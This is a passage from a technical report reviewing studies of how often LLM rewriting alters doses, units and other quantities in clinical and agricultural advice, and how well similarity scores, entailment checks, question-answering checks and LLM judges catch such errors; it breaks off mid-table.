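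*Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) reports a similar problem with speech transcripts, where LLMs correcting errors under simple prompts can return fluent text that departs from the input. This finding and the tapioca answer make repair one of the better-supported causes. Repair also requires guessing the intended text, so a more capable model would still face this problem.

*There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (Willison, 2026) quotes a writing policy for engineers in which Sophie Alpert argues that a rewrite loses information when the rewriter knows less than the author about what the author meant. This fits the tapioca case well, because the advisers knew what their abbreviations meant and Gemini had only the draft. Alpert also argues that every rewrite changes the meaning, which is too strong for a clean "2 ml per litre" that a model can just copy.

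Notes from a call may also contain a correction, such as "2 ml, sorry, 3 ml". *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) tested nine models on statements such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the abandoned day still influenced the prediction. The odds of Thursday over Monday were roughly 2 to 10 times higher than in a control text that gave Thursday as the day of a dinner instead. The correct day could still be the most likely answer, but a tidied version of a note with a corrected dose has a slightly higher chance of containing the wrong dose.

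### The pull of familiar values

Models learn from their training data which doses are common, and this knowledge can compete with the text in front of them. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked models questions with and without a page containing the answer. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 30 mg, the correct figure, when it had the page. The researchers then altered the page:

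| Dose on the page | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (the original) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

Across all the test's subjects, when the page was right and GPT-4o's own answer was wrong, the model still gave its own answer about 4 percent of the time. The test had this 2024 model answer questions, a task that leaves more room for remembered facts than rephrasing a sentence does.

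The pull can also affect single digits. Numbers in ordinary text begin with 1 about 30 percent of the time and with 9 less than 5 percent of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that open models produced too many low digits, even on tests where every digit was equally common in the right answers. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to double the last number in a list ending "1.81, 8.26", it picked 1.81 instead of 8.26. Disabling a small group of neurons reduced the bias and corrected some of the errors, which is good evidence that the bias has a cause inside these models. However, most of the tests involved arithmetic rather than rewriting.

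Larger models aren't necessarily less likely to replace unusual facts with familiar ones. In *When Less is More* (2026), models compressed a text into a short numerical code, and another model reconstructed the text from that code. The larger compressors made such replacements more often, for example changing a white strawberry to a red one. The effect should be much weaker in a rewriting pass, because the model still has access to the original words.

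Newer models also seem strongly inclined to follow the text they receive. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatments in clinical-trial reports with invented words, unrelated medicines, household objects and poisons. The nine models they tested, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence. Although this is alarming in a model that gives medical advice, it is reassuring for a rewriting pass, which should keep the values it is given. If a rewriting model does replace values with more familiar ones, it will probably change unusual doses most often, including those where an adviser had a good reason to depart from the standard rate.

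### Shortening and filling in

Shorter sentences often sound friendlier, and denominators and conditions are easy to cut. "Use 2 ml of profenofos" is grammatical even though it lacks a denominator, such as "per litre of water". Haque and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning biases models towards summarising by rewarding concise answers, but their experiment doesn't isolate this cause. Belem and colleagues examined whether length explained the changes in certainty, since deleting a hedge also shortens a sentence, and found that it did not fully explain them.

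A model can also add what a text of that kind normally contains. *Exploring the Feasibility of Multilingual Grammatical Error Correction with a Single LLM* (2025) includes an extreme case. Asked to correct the single word "love", a small model called TowerLLM returned "I am a student who loves to learn new things every day" and presented this as the original text. A model could similarly add an interval to a spray instruction that gives none, though a complete instruction leaves much less to add.

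### How digits are split

A popular explanation for models' numerical mistakes is how they split numbers into tokens. According to *AI-rithmetic* (2026), GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so "1000" becomes "100" and "0". Losing the second token would cut the chilli dose from 1,000 ml per hectare to 100 ml. Gemini 2.5 appears to use one token per digit. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and links this to their mistaken claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9.

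This evidence is mainly about calculating and comparing numbers, and it is mixed even for those tasks. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which single-digit tokens improved arithmetic, but *AI-rithmetic* found that models with such tokens tended to misalign digits more often. Copying requires no arithmetic, since a model can reproduce the tokens "100" and "0" without working out their value, just as it can copy "mcg" without using the fact that a milligram is a thousand times larger. Token splitting is therefore a weak explanation for a miscopied dose. It is more relevant if the model converts acres to hectares or ounces to millilitres during the rewrite.

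### Would temperature zero solve the problem?

Many systems pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. This helps when the right token is the most likely one. If "2" has a probability of 99 percent, random choice will produce something else about once in a hundred runs, and temperature zero will prevent that.

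But suppose a garbled source answer leads the model to give "acre" a probability of 60 percent and "litre" 40 percent, when "litre" is correct. Sampling from these probabilities would produce the wrong denominator in about six runs out of ten, while temperature zero would produce it every time because it always selects the most probable word.

Unwanted edits can persist even when sampling randomness is reduced or removed. Karpo and Chernodub used temperature zero wherever the model allowed it and still found widespread over-correction. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 percent, mostly by making claims sound more certain. Randomness does account for some unwanted edits, though. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reduced over-correction by generating several corrections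 and keeping the edits that enough of them shared. This method would still keep a wrong edit that appeared in nearly every version.

Some models don't let users set the temperature; Mo and colleagues could not set it for GPT-5 mini. Where the setting is available, temperature zero makes an error easier to reproduce and investigate. But if the pass gets a dose wrong, a second run on the same answer will probably give the same wrong dose, so agreement between the two runs is no evidence that the dose is right.

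## How often rewriting has changed quantities

Most published tests of rewriting asked the model for heavier rewriting than a tone pass, and few counted changes to doses separately. The closest match is a University of Bath study, *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines* (Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026), which gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, 20 guidelines from the Injectable Medicines Guide. Nurses in Britain's National Health Service use this online reference when they prepare and give injections. The prompts told GPT-4 to make the text clearer and easier to read without altering its content.

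Clearer guidelines can prevent mistakes. After researchers in an earlier study tested injection guidelines on users and redesigned them, error-free intravenous administration became 2.5 times as common. Few hospitals have the expertise to do this for all their local guidelines, so an LLM that could do part of the work would be valuable.

The Bath team also tried to stop GPT-4 from changing the content. When early prompts repeated the guide's detailed rules for human writers, GPT-4 applied them too broadly and left out or added information, so the team removed some of the rules. The prompts also told the model to proceed only if its version scored above 0.9 for similarity in meaning. The researchers knew that GPT-4 can't calculate such a score, but they hoped that mentioning one would make it stay closer to the original.

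Three intensive-care pharmacists then compared the original and revised texts without knowing which was which. They looked for clinically relevant differences in 153 subsections on topics such as dilution, method of administration and adverse effects.

| Difference | Found by at least one pharmacist | By at least two | By all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 30 (20%) | 16 | 8 |
| Addition | 7 (5%) | 1 | 0 |
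| Changed meaning | 18 (12%) | 2 | 0 |

A subsection could have more than one kind of difference, so between 20 and 36 percent of subsections had at least one. Only two of the 20 guidelines, those for levetiracetam and paracetamol, had no differences. Counting only the differences that all three pharmacists found lowers the rate to 5 percent of subsections, or eight omissions.

These figures cover every kind of clinical content, and the study doesn't give a separate rate for quantities, but the pharmacists' comments show that quantities did change. In one case "mg/mL" became "mg", the error illustrated by the earlier vial example. In another, information about one of a medicine's several doses disappeared. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) became "hypertension" (high blood pressure). Some revisions made a possible side effect sound probable, and some weakened a safety warning. A few subsections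 lost all their contents.

The researchers checked the medicines' names and the order of presentation themselves and found no changes. But each guideline is about one medicine, so its name is probably the hardest item to get wrong, whereas farm advice often names two or three chemicals in a single sentence.

GPT-4 went beyond a tone pass by shortening sentences and turning paragraphs into bullet points, and the pharmacists noted that it sometimes left information out to do so. Making the tone friendlier requires less cutting, so this omission rate probably overestimates the rate for tone edits. But shortening doesn't explain the "hypertension" error, and a unit is necessary information, so errors like these could occur in a lighter edit too.

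Human editors also drop details, but the study didn't measure how often. Although the guide's writers had revised the same 20 guidelines by hand, the pharmacists didn't check those versions for lost or altered content.

Even so, readability improved only modestly. The revised text scored about a third of a school grade lower on one readability formula and did not differ significantly on another. The pharmacists preferred GPT-4's version in 26 of 60 ratings, preferred the original in 11, and rated the two equal in the rest. Jones and colleagues advise authors not to use current LLMs on clinical guidelines without carefully checking the result.

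### Hospital notes and patients' stories

In a much larger project, *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) used three smaller models to rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen that a hospital could run on its own computers. The main prompt asked for "a diverse paraphrase" in high-quality clinical English and didn't tell the models to preserve every fact, so it encouraged more rewording than a prompt to adjust tone would.

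Checking facts was expensive, so the team did it for only 25 notes and two of the rewriting models. One Gemini model broke each note and its rewrite into single factual claims, more than 10,000 in total. Another judged whether the original supported each claim in the rewrite, and whether the rewrite contained each claim in the original. The team also tested whether rewriting long notes in pieces of about 150 words would preserve more of their content.

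| Model and notes | Claims in the rewrite that the original supports | Original claims that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all 25 notes | 90% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five long notes | 90% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same five in pieces | 87% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, all 25 notes | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B, five long notes | 96% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B, the same five in pieces | 94% | 78% |

Both models omitted far more claims than they invented, as GPT-4 did in the Bath study. The long notes had more than 2,000 words each, so the results for short pieces are more relevant to a typical advice answer. Even in short pieces, about a fifth of the claims were lost. Processing the notes in pieces also increased the share of unsupported claims, because a model given only part of a note may fill in the rest with invented details.

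The table doesn't show how many of the lost or unsupported claims involved numbers. One of the researchers sorted a sample of the unsupported claims by type and found that misread context was the most common problem, followed by errors in measurements. One rewrite gave a patient's breathing rate as 142 a minute, but 142 was the blood pressure. Another gave the blood pressure as "18/97", combining the breathing rate, 18, with a miscopied oxygen level, which should have been 96. Most of these numbers came from the original note, but the models had attached them to the wrong measurement, much like swapping the amounts of two chemicals.

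In a third example, the rewrite had the patient drinking one or two alcoholic drinks a day, while the original record had a range inside the kind of marker used to hide private details. Liu and colleagues replaced such markers with underscores before the rewriting, so the model probably saw a blank and filled it in. One model also named a patient John Doe. A system whose source answers contain blanks for values to be added later could have the same problem.

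The team also trained other programs on the rewritten notes. These programs predicted deaths and hospital readmissions about as well as programs trained on the originals, but they were worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on finer details. On that task, a standard accuracy score fell by 4 to 10 percent. A rewrite can therefore keep the general picture of a patient while losing details such as a dose.

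Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, gave models stricter instructions and still found invented values. They started with 1,000 patient cases from medical exam questions and had a Gemini model retell each one three times, once in a clinician's voice, once as a patient's story about money and work pressures, and once as a patient's story about family and tradition. Other models then rewrote the retellings as short clinical summaries, with instructions to keep every number and symptom, drop the emotion and family background, and add nothing.

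The team reports averages over 11 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters (the values a model learns in training). Among rewrites of the clinician-style texts, 8 percent contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the original. The figure was 29 percent for the stories about money and work and 19 percent for those about family and tradition. About a third of the rewrites of patients' stories also added a numerical age, typically eight years off.

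The 8 percent figure is the most relevant to a rewriting pass, because turning one clinical text into another requires little change of style. The higher rates suggest that the risk grows as the source's style differs more from the target style. A clinical summary normally includes an age, vital signs and a line about allergies, and the models often added these details even when the patient hadn't given them.

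Gemma 3 12B invented values in 5 percent of its rewrites of patients' stories, while Ministral 8B did so in 39 percent. All the models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling cannot have caused the inventions. The models may have memorized some of the invented values in training, since 12 percent of them matched the original exam question.

When the models had to answer the exam question from their own summary, each clinically relevant detail they had invented lowered the chance of a correct answer by about one percentage point. Rewriting patients' stories still improved the answers overall, presumably because the summaries removed distracting material. An operator who looked only at the improved average would have no reason to suspect that some values were made up.

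### Farm advice

There is less evidence from agriculture. In *KrishokTech*, Reza, Maria and colleagues (2026) describe a farm-advice system for Bengali speakers in Bangladesh that can send its answers as text messages. They took 100 long answers that contained doses and tried four ways of shortening them to 160 characters. The first cut off the end. The second used an LLM, which the paper doesn't name. The other two were programs that copied certain details from the answer, and the newer one also looked for the nearest chemical name.

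| Out of 100 answers | Cut off the end | LLM | First program | Newer program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose kept | 23 | 89 | 92 | 94 |
| Chemical kept | 20 | 56 | 34 | 63 |
| Both kept | 14 | 51 | 32 | 61 |
| Value invented | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for chemicals understate how often they were kept, because only 67 of the original answers contained a chemical that the scoring program could recognise. The LLM kept the chemical in 56 of those answers (84 percent). The newer program kept it in 63 (94 percent), helped by a list of chemicals that overlapped with the scorer's.

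The 11 lost doses are weak evidence about tone passes, because fitting a long answer into 160 characters forces a model to leave things out and a tone pass doesn't. Lost doses are also relatively easy to notice, since a farmer who reads "spray mancozeb" with no amount can tell that something is missing and ask. The one invented value is more worrying because it could look just like a real dose. But one case in 100 is too few for a reliable rate, and the true rate could plausibly be anything from a small fraction of 1 percent to about 5 percent.

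Farmer.Chat, the chatbot whose fact-extraction prompt appeared earlier, is closer to the setup in AgriLLM. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes an experimental two-stage version. First, a model trained on facts from expert-approved answers produces a list of short facts, such as applying 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice. Then another LLM, which the developers call the stitching layer, turns the list into a friendly reply. This second stage is supposed to add safety precautions and a suitable tone without changing the farming advice, so apart from the added precautions it is a rewriting pass.

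The developers tested the complete two-stage system on 200 questions about pesticides and compared its answers with experts' facts. They counted contradictions, such as a different dose, or "do" where the expert fact had "do not". The rate was 1.4 percent (about three cases) for the two-stage system and 3.2 percent (about six) for ordinary models without the special training. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. No version had more than two cases of a dose over twice the recommended amount.

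The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the stitching layer, because the two systems differed in their training as well. A contradiction could have come from the first model's list of facts or from the rewriting of that list. The developers compared the final answers with experts' facts, so they measured whether the answers were correct, not whether the rewriting preserved the first model's facts. Still, the stitching layer can have introduced at most about three detectable contradictions in this sample. A dropped denominator might not be counted as a contradiction, because an incomplete fact doesn't necessarily conflict with a complete one.

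The developers evaluated the stitching layer separately, but only for style and safety. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5, and the average safety score rose from 3.44 without stitching to between 3.72 and 4.10 with it, depending on which of three small models did the rewriting. Advice to wear gloves can raise a reply's safety score even if the dose is wrong. Yet fidelity would be unusually easy to test in this system, because the input to the rewriting pass is already a list of separate facts.

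### Numbers in scientific abstracts

The widest comparison of models comes from a study of whether programs that detect AI-written text still work when new models come out. For *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba, dated between June 2023 and August 2026, rewrite 4,000 abstracts from a scientific journal. To check that the nearly 92,000 rewrites still resembled the originals, they measured how many of the original numbers remained.

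Their program collected the distinct numbers in each original abstract and calculated the share that reappeared in the rewrite. The average share ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model from August 2026. The median was 1 for every version, so at least half of the rewrites kept every number.

Those scores are flattering, because an abstract with no numbers automatically scored 1, and about a third of the abstracts had none. One can remove their effect with a little arithmetic. If a share *p* of the abstracts contain numbers and the overall average is *m*, the average for those abstracts is

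(*m* − (1 − *p*)) / *p*

With *p* = 0.677, the range becomes roughly 0.63 to 0.86. On average, the models therefore failed to reproduce 14 to 37 percent of the numbers in an abstract that had any. A median of 1 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a third of the abstracts score 1 whatever the model does. A model can reach that median by keeping every number in only about a quarter of the rest.

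Those losses, however, are larger than a rewriting pass would cause. The models rewrote each abstract in two steps, first compressing it into a list of key points and then writing a new abstract from that list alone. They could recover a number missing from the list only by guessing it. In a rewriting pass, the model can see the full source answer as it writes. Llama 4 Maverick, which kept the smallest share of the numbers, also wrote the shortest abstracts, which suggests that much of the loss came from compression.

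The program also counted a number as lost when a model had only reformatted it, for example by writing 0.37 as 37 percent. At the same time, it missed several of the most dangerous changes. It did not check for invented numbers, and it would have given full marks to a rewrite that swapped two values or changed milligrams to micrograms.

Some models preserved capitalised terms, including acronyms such as DNA and many proper names, slightly less often than numbers. The average share of these terms preserved ranged from 0.704 to 0.870 across models. GPT-5.6 Terra, a version from June 2026, had the lowest average, so newer models did not always preserve more of the text.

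Two people also read 80 of the rewrites, half by GPT-5 and half by Llama 4 Maverick, and noted recurring differences from the originals. One rewrite described a titration (a lab measurement procedure) that the original abstract didn't mention. Another narrowed a finding about Eurasians to Europeans and East Asians, and a third dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase. The readers did not estimate how common such changes were, but they found them in rewrites by models much larger than those that rewrote the hospital notes.

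### Repeated editing

An answer may go through more than one rewrite. A service could have one model correct the grammar, another soften the tone and a third shorten the result for a text message, or it could rewrite its stored answers each time it changes its style. Small losses can then add up, as they did when Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase the same sentences five times.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this build-up with DELEGATE-52, a set of tests covering 52 kinds of documents, including recipes, accounts, subtitles and computer code. Each task consists of an edit and a second edit that should undo it. For example, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the final file matches the original,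 so the researchers don't need people to write correct answers.

Each kind of document has its own program for comparing contents. The recipe program extracts the ingredients with their amounts and units, the steps and the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. This is close to comparing dosage records, and it avoids the main fault of counting exact numbers, which is that equivalent amounts are treated as changes.

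The researchers tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 edits. These are the average scores for the best three and, for comparison, an older model:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The edits were much harder than rewriting for tone. The documents were several thousand tokens long, and the models also received a larger amount of related but irrelevant text. The percentages are weighted scores, so 96.8 percent doesn't mean that 3.2 percent of the quantities changed. The table is better evidence of how errors accumulate than of how often a single dose would change.

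GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91 percent after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48 percent and Kimi scored 64. An operator who tests one rewriting pass and then adds two more would therefore need to test all three in sequence.

Giving a model tools that let it change only the necessary words doesn't ensure that it will leave the rest of the text alone. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and the models' scores fell by a further 6 points on average. The models mostly used the tools to write files out instead of making small edits with code, and the extra steps gave them more text to keep track of. The researchers describe their set-up as basic, and a system designed for small edits might do better.

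The models also generally did worse on ordinary prose than on code. Almost all of them could edit Python code without loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 percent after 20 edits in only 11 of the 52 fields. Advice to farmers and patients is prose, though a short instruction gives a model far fewer chances to make a mistake than these documents did.

### Would a current model change a short dose?

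There are reasons to doubt that these results apply to a two-line instruction. Many of the tasks asked the model to shorten, reorganise or reconstruct a text. GPT-4 is from 2023, and the models that rewrote the hospital notes and patients' stories were small. The best models made no errors in some of the copying tests described earlier, so a current model might have no trouble with "2 ml per litre".

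A good current model making a light edit to a short, clean source answer probably has an error rate far below the rates in this section. GPT-4 changed no medicine names even in a heavy revision, and two of the four AgriLLM examples kept every amount, unit and denominator.

But copying tests measure only part of what a rewriting pass does. A model copying a list has to reproduce every item, while a model improving a paragraph also has to select which words to keep. It can copy "2 ml" correctly and still drop "per litre" because the sentence reads more smoothly without it. The earlier tests of paraphrasing and grammar correction showed that even strong recent models were less reliable at leaving wording unchanged than at copying.

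Source answers are sometimes flawed too, and copying the tapioca answer more accurately would not have fixed it. Liu and colleagues likewise found that models struggled with clinical shorthand and, as a result, changed a blood pressure into a breathing rate. A service that rewrites call-centre notes is likely to make more errors than one that polishes finished prose, even with the same model.

"Almost perfect" could mean one changed quantity in 100 answers or one in 100,000, and an operator can't tell from the existing studies which is closer to the actual rate.

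### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have counted how often a dose changes when an LLM is asked to fix only grammar or tone. The grammar experiments in the previous section counted unnecessary edits or compared the meaning of essays, and the studies in this section counted facts or numbers lost in heavier rewriting. But several teams have already produced the texts needed for such a count.

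AgriLLM's rewritten test answers are one such collection. Liu and colleagues tested a prompt asking for "minimal changes" and "slight adjustments", which is close to a light rewriting pass. They measured how similar the rewritten notes were to the originals and how well they worked as training data, but they fact-checked only the looser paraphrases.

Nakajima and Mizuno came closest to testing a tone pass. They had all 23 model versions rewrite 500 of the abstracts in a single step, to check whether their findings depended on the two-step prompt. The instruction was "Improve the clarity and coherence of my writing", but the prompt also set a limit of 250 words and asked for a text that general readers could follow, so the rewriting was still somewhat heavier than a tone pass. They used the roughly 11,500 rewrites to test their detectors. Their number-counting program could be run on the same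 texts with little extra work. Abstracts contain few doses, but the result would show how much of the loss disappears when a model has the original text available as it writes, and whether the newest versions still lose any numbers.

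## What similarity scores, second models and human reviewers catch and miss

An operator can check a rewrite by calculating its similarity to the source answer, having a second model compare the two texts, or having a person read both. In published tests, each method has missed a wrong number or unit. The methods fail for different reasons, so an operator can choose the one that suits a particular kind of change.

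### How similarity scores treat a changed digit

BLEU, one of the scores Didwania and colleagues used on AgriLLM's drafts, calculates the share of a text's word sequences that also appear in a reference text, separately for sequences of one, two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares together, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference.

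Li and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this method with an example from PharmMT, their system for turning doctors' shorthand into plain directions. The pharmacist's version was "take 1 tablet by mouth every morning and every evening." One machine-written version had "&" in place of "and", while another began "take 10 tablets". Both scored 0.70 on BLEU. The calculation is easy to reproduce if the full stop counts as a word:

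| Runs shared with the pharmacist's version | "&" for "and" | "10 tablets" for "1 tablet" |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Two words | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Three words | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Four words | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| METEOR | 0.91 | 0.98 |

BLEU depends on how many words change and where they are, regardless of their meaning. The edit that creates a tenfold overdose changes two words, and the ampersand edit changes one. But the ampersand is in the middle of the sentence, where it breaks more of the long word sequences that BLEU matches.

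METEOR compares single words and counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. Because "tablets" matches "tablet", the number is the only difference left, and the overdose scores higher than the harmless version.

Both scores can also penalise a correct direction. "Apply 1 drop into each eye at bedtime" means the same as the pharmacist's "instill 1 drop into both eyes at bedtime", but it scores 0 on BLEU, because the two share no run of four words, and 0.77 on METEOR. The inhaler direction to which PharmMT added a HandiHaler scores 0.90 on METEOR. METEOR therefore gives a correct direction a lower score than one with an unrequested device, and gives both lower scores than one with a tenfold overdose.

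A team that chose its system by similarity scores such as BLEU and METEOR could remove a safety feature. Li and colleagues added a step that discarded any draft whose numbers didn't match the doctor's direction and used the doctor's wording instead. With this step, BLEU fell from 67.2 to 66.2 and METEOR from 82.9 to 79.6 on a 100-point scale.

### Scores based on meaning

BERTScore and embedding similarity are supposed to compare meaning instead of exact words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses to represent a word or a text, and items with similar meanings tend to have similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is cosine similarity:

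cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. BERTScore computes an embedding for each token in its context, matches it with the most similar token in the other text, and averages the similarity scores. "Embedding similarity" usually means the cosine similarity between two embeddings, one for each whole text.

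Averaging token scores hides small changes. If a rewrite changed one digit in a 50-token answer, and that digit scored zero while the other 49 tokens matched perfectly, the average would still be 49/50, or 0.98. In practice the digit would score well above zero, because "2" and "5" appear in similar contexts.

GPT-4's revisions of the Bath guidelines scored high on similarity even though they included the lost "/mL" and the "hypertension" error described earlier. Jones and colleagues calculated a BERTScore for each of the 20 revised guidelines, and the scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. For comparison, they cite an average of 0.815 for two professional translations of the same sentences.

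The scores didn't separate the good revisions from the bad ones either:

| Guideline | BERTScore | What the pharmacists found |
|---|---|---|
| Fentanyl | 0.96 | at least one difference |
| Amiodarone | 0.95 | one of the four guidelines where differences were concentrated |
| Paracetamol | 0.94 | no differences |
| Levetiracetam | 0.92 | no differences |
| Amoxicillin | 0.91 | one of the four |
| Propofol | 0.91 | one of the four |
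| Furosemide | 0.88 | one of the four |

Jones and colleagues suggest that future systems should calculate the score with a program after the rewrite, and reject or repeat any rewrite below a threshold. If the threshold were the 0.9 in their prompt, the program would have rejected the furosemide rewrite but passed those for amiodarone, amoxicillin and propofol. A threshold does not protect against a wrong dose, but it is still worth having for gross failures, such as a subsection that loses all its contents, especially if the program scores each subsection separately.

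### Readability formulas can reward a loss

Readability scores don't compare a rewrite with the source answer, so they can improve when the rewrite leaves out something important. For example, "Take one tablet a day unless you are also taking anticoagulants" has 11 words and 20 syllables and scores about grade 10 on the Flesch-Kincaid formula. Without the warning, "Take one tablet a day" scores below grade 1.

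Jones and colleagues report that in studies of patient information, better readability often came with omitted content. They note that removing complex concepts is likely to make a text easier to understand. An operator who tracks only readability could therefore mistake a growing number of omissions for improvement.

### Entailment and question answering

A second model can compare the texts more directly. An entailment model estimates whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A program can use such a model to test whether each sentence of the rewrite follows from the source answer.

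An entailment check has to run in both directions. "Use 2 ml of profenofos" follows from "use 2 ml of profenofos per litre of water", so a rewrite that drops "per litre of water" should pass a check of whether the rewrite follows from the original. Checking whether the original follows from the rewrite would expose the loss, because it doesn't.

A question-answering check takes more steps. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) describes one for plain-language summaries of medical research. The program picks out key phrases in a summary, writes questions that those phrases answer, and discards any question the summary can't answer. Another model answers the remaining questions from the original abstract. If a sentence in the summary seems to add an explanation, the program also searches medical reference works. Finally, it compares the model's answers with the key phrases.

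For a rewritten dose, the program might generate a question about how much profenofos goes into a litre of water. If the answer was 5 ml in the rewrite and 2 ml in the source, the mismatch would reveal the change. But this works only if the program generates a question about the number, and PlainQAFact often doesn't. In one faulty summary, a range of values had become "0". The program generated a question about the word "physicians" in the same sentence, got matching answers, and never checked the number.

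You and Guo examined 109 errors on a set of LLM-written summaries. They attributed 52 to mislabelled test data and the other 57 to the program. Missed numbers caused 16 of those 57, more than any other fault. The prompt probably contributed, since it specifies "the most important keywords", and a number is not an obvious keyword. The final step is also poorly suited to doses because it compares answers using BERTScore. An exact comparison would be simpler and safer for answers such as "2 ml" and "5 ml".

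### How well models detect planted errors

You and Guo also tested how well their program and seven other methods could tell true summaries from altered ones. They took 200 summaries written by researchers and had GPT-4o change every sentence by replacing a number or name, swapping a word for a near-synonym, broader term or opposite, or negating the statement. Some number changes were meant to be modest, and the prompt's example turns 59 million infections into 64 million. In a second test, a program without an LLM replaced the names of diseases and other medical concepts with related ones.

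The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen true summary above a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Method | Type | Mixed changes | Names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| PlainQAFact | question answering | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| QAFactEval | question answering | 93.5% | 89.4% |
| AlignScore | model trained to match claims to a source | 89.6% | 75.9% |
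| Llama 3.1 8B | LLM judge | 83.4% | 65.7% |
| SummaC | entailment | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| QuestEval | question answering | 66.4% | 66.0% |
| DAE | entailment | 55.0% | 56.8% |

An LLM judge is a model that is given both texts and told to rate or compare them. GPT-4o was excellent at this, but the small Llama model was not, particularly when only names had changed. A service that runs a small model on its own computers should therefore not assume that the model can check its own rewrites.

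Even GPT-4o's result probably overstates how well it would detect one wrong dose. Each altered summary had an error in every sentence, and a similar set of summaries in the same study averaged about 14 sentences. A judge could miss most of the errors and still rate the altered version lower. A rewritten spray instruction may contain only one changed digit, so the judge would have one chance to find it. The table also can't show whether any method is good at catching number changes, because You and Guo don't report those separately.

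GPT-4o did much worse on summaries written by other LLMs, with an AUC of 75.7 percent. That figure is uncertain, because only 33 of those summaries counted as faulty and You and Guo found many of the labels unreliable. In the first test, GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 6.3 over five runs, compared with 0.1 for PlainQAFact. Some of that variation may come from running the judge at a temperature of 1.

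A checker is also likely to do better on a rewriting pass, because a tone rewrite shouldn't add anything. Plain-language summaries often add definitions and background that aren't in the abstract, so the checker has to separate helpful additions from false ones. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and a current one would probably do better. GPT-4o cost about one cent and took two seconds per summary, while PlainQAFact took about 30 seconds.

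A checker can perform much better when it examines less text at once. PlainQAFact had an AUC of 96.4 percent on another set of summaries when it checked them sentence by sentence, but only 84.7 percent when it checked each summary whole. An LLM judge would probably also do better checking one sentence at a time, provided it still sees the whole source answer.

In the study by You and Guo, the Llama judge's task was to give a score from 0 to 100. For a working system, a list of differences showing the original and new wording side by side would be more useful. A program or person could then confirm each difference, including a lost waiting period that a score of 95 would hide.

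A judge can also share the rewriting model's mistakes. If Gemini read "potashac" as a misspelling of "potash", another model might do the same and approve the rewrite. A judge from a different company may help, but both models would still be guessing what the word means.

### Splitting an answer into facts

A model can split each text into single facts and compare those instead of whole texts or sentences. DG-EVAL, the evaluation method in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, does this with a series of LLM prompts. One prompt splits an answer into facts that each make one claim. Another matches them with an expert's facts, even if the wording differs, so "three weeks after transplanting" matches "at 21 days after transplanting". The developers then calculate recall, the share of expert facts that the answer contains, and precision, the share of the answer's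 facts that match an expert fact.

A separate prompt looks for contradictions. It tells the model to put units into a standard form and break each fact into parts, including its subject, numbers, timing, method and polarity (whether it is a "do" or a "do not"). The model then applies rules such as these:

| The two facts | Contradiction? |
|---|---|
| "Water daily" and "avoid daily watering" | yes, with high confidence |
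| Numeric ranges that don't overlap | yes, with high confidence |
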